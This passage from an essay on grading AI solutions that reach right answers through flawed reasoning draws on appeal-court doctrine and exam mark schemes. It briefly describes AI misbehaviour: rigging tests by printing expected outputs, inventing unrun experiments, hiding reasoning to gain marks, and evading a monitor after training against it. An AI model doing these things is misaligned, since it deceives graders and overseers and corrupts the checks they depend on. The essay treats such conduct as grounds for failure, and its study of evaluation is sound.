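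Models with higher reasoning scores tend to be more accurate, but the link is loose, since the model ranked second for reasoning was eighth for accuracy. The reasoning scores also cover traces with wrong answers, so a model could score low because it often fails, rather than because its correct solutions are flawed.

The most informative comparison is in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), who trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from valid traces, some from traces with part of the text shuffled, and some from traces that belonged to other problems. The training problems had up to 15 operations. The table shows accuracy at that length and on longer problems.

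| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The models in the second and last rows never wrote a valid trace. They still correctly answered 99.9 and 81.7 per cent of all the problems of up to 15 operations, most of which were shorter than the ones in the table. On problems of 20 operations, the model trained on lightly shuffled traces failed about as often as the one trained on valid traces. The model trained on other problems' traces failed five times as often, and always answering zero would have been almost as accurate.

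An invalid trace doesn't by itself predict failure. A lightly shuffled trace still contains most of the information needed for the problem, while a trace from another problem contains none of it. A grader who wants to predict later failure should probably check whether the needed information survives the error. This evidence comes from very small models on one artificial task, and the comparison is between models rather than between solutions by the same model.

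In the same experiment, unfamiliar problems made both invalid reasoning and wrong answers more common, which shows how the two can occur together without one causing the other. When the model trained on valid traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid 31.6 per cent of the time on the longest problems but hardly ever on familiar ones. More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

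### How to measure the ratio

Comparing a model's sound and flawed solutions to the same problem wouldn't show whether a harmless error predicts later failure. Suppose a tester collects 16 solutions to one problem from a model, sorts the correct ones into sound and flawed, and then gives the model a variant in a new session. The model has no record of the earlier solutions, so its chance of failing the variant is the same whichever solution the tester pairs with it. For that problem, the ratio of the failure rate after flawed solutions to the rate after sound ones would be exactly 1, even if the model misread the pack size half the time.

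A tester can avoid this by comparing across problems and models. For each model and problem, the tester randomly picks one solution that reached the correct answer, grades its reasoning as sound or flawed, and records how the model does on variants in new sessions. For long tasks, the tester can instead leave one of the model's own earlier solutions in the conversation, randomly choosing a sound or a flawed one, and then have the model solve the variant. This design measures whether the model reuses its mistake and allows a fair comparison within a single problem.

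The comparison across problems has to control for difficulty. Suppose a model gives 100 correct solutions to easy problems, 10 of them flawed, and 100 to hard problems, 50 of them flawed. It then fails on 5 per cent of the variants of the easy problems and 40 per cent of the variants of the hard ones, whether or not its earlier reasoning was sound. Although the flaws have no effect, the overall failure rate is almost twice as high after flawed solutions (34 per cent) as after sound ones (17.5 per cent), because most of the flawed solutions are to hard problems.

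Nyandwi and colleagues studied which reasoning habits go with right answers. Across all their language models, traces that expressed uncertainty reached the right answer 13.9 percentage points less often. They then compared eight traces for each of 250 problems, and the difference disappeared for the thinking model. Models may simply express more doubt about harder questions.

To control for difficulty, the tester can run each original problem many more times and compare flawed and sound solutions only among problems where the model's success rates are similar. This also deals with what *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls brittle successes, where a model's main answer is right but, for example, fewer than 30 per cent of its other attempts are. On such problems, a sound solution may owe as much to luck as a flawed one.

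Each problem needs several variants. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses one version with changed numbers and another that keeps the numbers but changes the wording, and has a strong model check that both can be solved. If the model being tested fails only when the numbers change, it probably relied on recall or a lucky coincidence. If it also fails on the reworded version, that would suggest it was never reliable on that problem. The changed numbers should make common faulty methods give wrong answers.

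If variant attempts fail 10 per cent of the time after flawed solutions and 5 per cent after sound ones, a ratio of 2, the tester would need about 430 independent attempts in each group. That gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With five variants per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same problem, about 190 solutions of each kind would be enough. Matching for difficulty would increase that number.

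Finding 190 flawed solutions could be the hardest part. If 15.6 per cent of correct solutions contain a false statement, as in Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, the tester has to grade about 1,200 correct solutions. If only solutions with failed arguments count, the rate drops to 1.3 per cent and the tester has to grade about 14,600. Older or smaller models would supply flawed solutions faster, but the ratio measured on them might not apply to the best current models.

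AI graders could read that many solutions, but their mistakes would hide much of the effect. Suppose the true failure rates are 25 per cent for flawed solutions and 5 per cent for sound ones, and the graders miss half of the flawed solutions and wrongly flag a tenth of the sound ones. If 15.6 per cent of solutions are flawed, a true ratio of 5 would appear as about 2. The tester would therefore need people to check at least a sample from both groups to estimate the graders' error rates and correct for them.

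## Turning the legal tests into a grading rule

Nobody has measured how strongly a harmless error predicts later failure, but graders still have to score flawed solutions that reach correct answers. The rule below is new and combines the courts' tests with the evidence on graders. No court or examining board uses it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Decide whether the grade certifies the answer, the argument or the method.
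2. Fail any solution that contains one of a few listed errors, whatever its effect on the answer.
3. For any other error, put the true premise in place of the false one and see whether the argument still reaches the answer.
4. Decide in advance who loses if the effect stays unclear, and how much checking the stakes justify.
5. Accept the solution, accept it with a correction, send it back, or reject it.

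### What the grade certifies

A grader can certify the answer, the argument or the method, depending on who will use the grade. The answer matters to the teacher buying pens, the argument to a pupil or mathematician who will build on it, and the method to an examiner measuring ability or a developer training the model.

A solution can be good enough for the teacher but not for the examiner, so a grader who serves both should give separate verdicts. From a score of 7 out of 10, the teacher wouldn't know that she can safely buy 4 packs, and the examiner wouldn't know that the model misread a number.

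Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, allow for this choice in OSVerify, their automated checker for research-level solutions. OSVerify classifies each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial, and what counts as minor depends on the task. They note that an error nobody would mind in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

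### Errors that fail a solution whatever their effect

Some graders fail an argument for any error. Under a prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), an AI grader must mark the reasoning as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported, even when the answer is right. Few long arguments would pass this test. When Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in all of them.

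An error should go on a grader's list only if its effect is too hard to measure, it always makes the process unfair, or the rule it breaks protects something besides an accurate result. These criteria resemble the reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Weaver* for treating errors as structural. Four errors seem to qualify for the list.

Interfering with the check damages the grading framework, as a biased judge damages a trial. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass every test, but the results don't show whether it works.

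Nobody can measure the effect of invented evidence. If a model reports an experiment it never ran, a reader can't tell which of its other reports to believe. Banning invented evidence also protects the reader's ability to check the work, which matters even when the conclusion is true.

An argument that assumes its conclusion always fails as an argument, because it would support a wrong answer equally well. The grader has no separate premise to correct. Similarly, in *Sullivan*, the jury had never made a valid finding for the judges to review.

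An unexplained jump to the answer also leaves nothing to review. The grader's instructions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* give the example of a model that sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then writes the correct answer, x = 73, which nothing in the working supports. Leaving out a routine subtraction is less serious, because a reader can work it out from the lines already there.

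If the AI's reasoning is circular or has unexplained jumps, the argument and the method fail, but the teacher can still use an answer she has checked herself. If the AI interferes with the check, the answer fails too, because the interference removes the evidence that the answer is right. The answer also fails if the AI invents evidence, unless someone can confirm the answer in another way.

As with structural errors, the grader applies the list by type of error and doesn't reconsider it in each case. This will sometimes reject a solution whose author could easily have done the work properly, which is a good reason to keep the list short. The misread pack size doesn't belong on the list, because a grader can compare the number with the question and work out exactly what difference the misreading made.

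### Correcting the other errors

The grader first crosses out the false step. If the remaining steps no longer lead to the answer, the grader puts in the true premise from the question and follows those steps as written. The pen solution passes this test.

A grader should correct a repeated mistake everywhere it appears. In the physics solution where an extra factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels out, a grader who removed only one could turn a right answer into a wrong one and wrongly conclude that the error was material. If the argument also depends on a second, unrelated mistake, the grader should send the solution back, because correcting that mistake too would amount to writing the solution.

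If the grade certifies the method, the grader has to change the numbers as well as correct the premise, because the model may make the same mistake again. For example, the grader could ask about 45 pupils.

All this assumes that someone has found the error. In an appeal, the losing side's lawyers point out the errors and the judges rule on them. A grader usually has to do both jobs, and Nie and colleagues found it useful to separate them. In OSVerify, one model looks for possible errors by reading the whole solution and then smaller and smaller parts of it. Another model considers each suspected error separately, and OSVerify rejects the solution if at least one is substantial.

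On a set of research-level problems, the researchers measured how well the same model separated good from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific suspected errors. Judging suspected errors can't fully replace judging whole solutions, because an error that nobody suspects never reaches the second model.

### Who loses when the effect is unclear

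Sometimes the grader can't tell whether an error mattered. When a court can't tell, the prosecution loses under *Chapman* and the defendant loses under *Olano*. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Foundation Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), from an English exam board, gives the pupil the benefit of the doubt if an examiner suspects that a right answer came from a wrong method. The pupil loses marks only where there is no doubt.

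That is reasonable for a school exam, where one undeserved mark does little harm. A hospital using a model's dose calculation should do the opposite and reject the solution unless someone can show that the error was harmless.

Nie and colleagues consider a search for rare discoveries, where rejecting a valid solution is the worst mistake. They limit the share of valid solutions that the checker may reject, then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. OSVerify runs its second model several times on each suspected error and rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" verdicts reaches a threshold. Raising that threshold increases the burden of proof for rejecting a solution.

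Experts then review whatever the checker passes. The number of reviews for each valid solution it keeps is

1 + (1 − q)(1 − TNR) / [q(1 − FNR)]

where q is the share of solutions that are valid, TNR is the share of invalid solutions that the checker rejects, and FNR is the share of valid ones that it rejects.

Suppose 5 per cent of solutions are valid and the checker is allowed to reject 5 per cent of those. On a set of competition problems, a vote among repeated AI judgments rejected 38.4 per cent of the invalid solutions under that limit, which would leave experts with about 13 solutions to review for each valid one. OSVerify rejected 70.4 per cent, which would leave about 7, and a version with extra training rejected 89.6 per cent, which would leave about 3.

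A stricter burden can make a checker useless. When the researchers allowed no false rejections on these problems, OSVerify without the extra training couldn't reject any invalid solutions. The trained version still rejected 85.8 per cent of them.

### When a further check pays

A grader should check further when

p × L > c

where p is the chance of a material error, L is the loss from relying on the solution if it has one, and c is the cost of the check.

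Two of the 154 right answers in the physics experiment had failed arguments, so p is about 1.3 per cent. Suppose a check takes ten minutes. If a failed argument would waste 1,000 minutes of a colleague's work, the expected loss from skipping the check is 13 minutes, so the check is worth doing. If it would waste only 200 minutes, the expected loss is 2.6 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. The break-even point is a loss of about 770 minutes, or 77 times the length of the check.

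Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 154 solutions are independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.6 per cent. A loss of 20 times the cost of the check wouldn't justify it even at the top of that range, and a loss of 100 times the cost wouldn't justify it at the bottom.

The formula also assumes that the check always finds the error. If it finds only a share d of material errors, the condition becomes d × p × L > c. Yeadon and colleagues report that their AI graders caught the two failed arguments 87.5 per cent of the time without the answer key and 56 per cent of the time with it. If L is 100 times c, the check would meet the condition at the first rate but not at the second, though two solutions are far too few to rely on either rate.

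False alarms add to the time checking takes. Without the key, the graders wrongly flagged 34.5 per cent of the sound solutions on average. If a person needs half an hour to clear up each false alarm, that adds about ten minutes per solution, which doubles the time the check takes. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, flagged only 3.9 per cent, which would add just over a minute.

The value of p also depends on what the grade is for. If any false statement would mislead the reader, p was 15.6 per cent in the same experiment, and checking is worthwhile once the loss is more than about six times the burden of checking.

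### Choosing the verdict

The grader accepts a solution if the error doesn't affect what the grade certifies. If the argument works with the true premise, but people will read or reuse the false one, the grader accepts the solution with a correction. An appeal court does much the same when it upholds a judgment and publishes the correct reason.

The grader has to send some solutions back to the model. If the model recommended Ana for promotion because it misread her sales figures, correcting the figures doesn't determine who should get the job, so the model has to compare the candidates again. The grader should also send a solution back when its effect on the next problem is unclear and a new attempt would help clarify it. The grader should reject a solution only if it contains one of the listed errors or its argument still fails after the correction.

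The table applies the rule to the four types of error that Yeadon and colleagues found in reasoning that reached right answers. It uses the misread pack size as the robust number.

| Error | Grade certifies the answer | Grade certifies the argument | Grade certifies the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired: a quantity first given as one, later calculated correctly | Accept | Accept, deleting the false line if it still stands | Accept |
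| Side claim: a wave's phase is wrong, but the question asks for its amplitude | Accept | Accept with a correction | Accept, for finding amplitudes only |
| Robust number: packs of 12 misread as 11 | Accept | Accept with a correction | Send back with changed numbers |
| Failed argument: a frequency "falls" because an amplitude does | Accept only if someone confirms it independently | Reject | Reject |

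How a grader applies the robust-number row depends on why the answer stayed correct despite the error. Rounding hides the misread pack size for only some class sizes, so trying a new class size is a fair test. The extra factor of 1 or −1 cancels whichever value it takes, so a grader who understands this can accept the method without another attempt.

### How examiners treat the same errors

Examining boards have long marked flawed solutions that reach correct answers, and their instructions to examiners match much of this rule. Cambridge International's *Mathematics 9709/11 Paper 1 Pure Mathematics 1 May/June 2023 Mark Scheme* (2023) has a provision that fits the pen solution almost exactly. A candidate who misreads a number loses only 1 mark if they use the misread number consistently and the error changes neither the difficulty nor the method.

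Examiners also use follow-through marks, which give credit for correct work based on an earlier mistake. SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), for Scottish schools, requires markers to keep marking after an error and give credit if the remaining work is about as hard as it should have been. A candidate who repeats an error within a question doesn't lose marks for it again. In an example from AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), a pupil miscopies 12.5 as 15.2 halfway through a trigonometry problem and still earns all three method marks, losing only the mark for the answer. Under Uesato and colleagues' step labels, everything after the miscopied number would count as incorrect.

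Markers of the British Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for strong school students, care more about whether the whole argument works. *BMO Marking*, a guide from the UK Mathematics Trust, which runs the competition, describes how markers first decide whether the candidate has essentially solved the problem. If so, they start from 10 and take marks off. Otherwise, they start from 0 and give a few marks for progress.

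A candidate who has essentially solved the problem can lose few marks for a false statement. In one question, candidates are given most of the digits of 34! and must find the rest. A candidate who makes one mistake adding up the known digits, but otherwise solves the problem correctly, loses no marks. Two or more such mistakes lose 1 mark. In a geometry proof, a claim that fails for some triangles loses 2 marks if the proof is easy to repair. Proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement loses 3 marks. But a candidate who writes only the correct digits for 34! gets no marks.

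| Examiner | Wrong number in a sound method | Right answer with no working |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge International | Lose 1 mark for a consistent misreading | Depends on the question |
| AQA | Lose up to 2 accuracy marks for a misreading | Full marks, unless the question asks for working |
| SQA | Lose the next process mark for a copying error | No marks, unless the instructions say otherwise |
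| UKMT | Lose nothing for one arithmetic slip | No marks |

UKMT's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers' report* (2025) describes a problem that asked how many ways eleven pieces, ten of them L-shaped, could fit back together into a square grid with the smallest piece in a given position. Many candidates reached the right number, 2025, but scored less than half marks because they assumed without proof that the pieces must sit inside one another in order of size. The markers were forgiving, however, when a candidate counted 11 L-shaped pieces instead of 10.

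An incomplete solution in that competition can earn up to 4 marks, and on many problems no candidate can score exactly 5. A similar gap would be useful in rubric rewards, because a reward that only adds up points for good steps can give a respectable score to a solution whose argument fails.

Two boards' treatment of the same mistake shows why the purpose matters. In the Cambridge paper, candidates had to solve 4 sin θ + tan θ = 0 for angles between 0 and 180 degrees. Since sin θ is never zero in that range, dividing by it is safe, but a candidate who does so gets at most 2 of the 3 marks. In the 2025 olympiad, many candidates divided an equation by x − y without considering that x might equal y. That case has no real solutions, so they still found all the right answers, but they got low scores.

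The grading rule gives a similar result. The Cambridge candidate's argument is missing only the remark that sin θ isn't zero, which follows from the question. The olympiad candidate had to show that there were no other solutions, and ruling out x = y takes separate algebra, so a grader who supplied it would be completing the candidate's proof.

Examiners are also wary when the candidate knows the answer in advance. SQA's markers don't give the last mark of a "show that" question for work that follows from an error, and Cambridge's examiners check the working more carefully when the question paper gives the result. Graders have reason to be equally wary when a model may have memorised the answer.

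School exams can reward candidates for hiding their reasoning, though. Under AQA's rules, a pupil who writes only "4 packs" gets full marks if the question doesn't ask for working, but one who shows a division by 11 before giving the same answer may lose an accuracy mark. That matters little in an exam that pupils take once, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts and can learn to leave out the reasoning that loses marks.

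### Where the legal comparison breaks down

Unlike an appeal court's review of a past judgment, a training reward changes what the model does next. In *United States v. Hasting* (1983), a lower court had overturned convictions after a prosecutor commented on the defendants' silence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges shouldn't reverse for a harmless error just to discipline prosecutors, especially when there are narrower ways to deter misconduct. The objection in a separate opinion was that those other ways might already have failed.

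Incentives still seem to influence appeals. In *Harmless Error* (2001), Landes and Posner studied more than 1,000 defendants who appealed to federal courts between 1996 and 1998. They found that courts were more likely to treat an error as harmful if the prosecutor or judge had made it on purpose.

A developer uses the reward only to change future behaviour, so the correction test can't decide the reward by itself. Relying on it alone would excuse the misread pack size for a class of 40 however often the model misread it. The developer should use the method column of the table. The choice of purpose and the list of automatic failures still apply, and the list matters more in training because a model that earns rewards by interfering with the check will do it again.

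The Court's preference for narrower remedies also applies to grading. Penalising every false line can teach a model to hide its mistakes, and Yeadon and colleagues cite research in which training against a monitor led to reasoning that evaded it. Changing the class size from 40 to 45 makes the misreading produce a wrong answer, without penalising the model's written reasoning.

Courts also protect interests that a model doesn't have. In *Weaver*, court staff kept a murder defendant's mother and her minister out of the courtroom during two days of jury selection. His lawyer didn't object, and the defendant raised the issue only five years later. If his lawyer had objected at trial and raised the issue on direct appeal, he would have automatically received a new trial. Because he complained late, he had to show that the closure had probably changed the verdict or made the trial fundamentally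 unfair, and he lost. The Court cited the cost and uncertainty of a late retrial and the value of settled judgments.

A model has no liberty at stake in a grade and no legal right to a fair hearing, so the grader has no general reason to favour the solution when in doubt. Step 4 must therefore be based on the losses to the people who use the grade. The list in step 2 still applies because the reasons for it concern readers and the reliability of the check. Finality matters only for practical reasons, for example when a company has already chosen a model based on published scores and would have to reconsider.

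The third difference favours the grader, because a grader can give a model the same problem twenty times, while a court can't easily repeat a trial. Aidid worries that arbitrary errors by AI tools will defeat ordinary harmless-error review, but repeated attempts can at least show how often a model makes the same error.

Reruns are cheap, so they can be worth doing even when the possible loss is small. If a person's review costs £10 and a rerun costs 10p, a 1.3 per cent chance of a material error justifies the review only when the possible loss is above about £770, but it justifies a rerun from about £7.70, provided the rerun would reveal the error. Step 4's burden of proof then matters mainly where a rerun can't settle the question, such as when the developer has withdrawn the model or keeps its traces private. Reruns are less useful for a grade that certifies the argument. Twenty more attempts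 can show that a model usually reads the pack size correctly, but someone still has to read a proof to find out whether it is valid.
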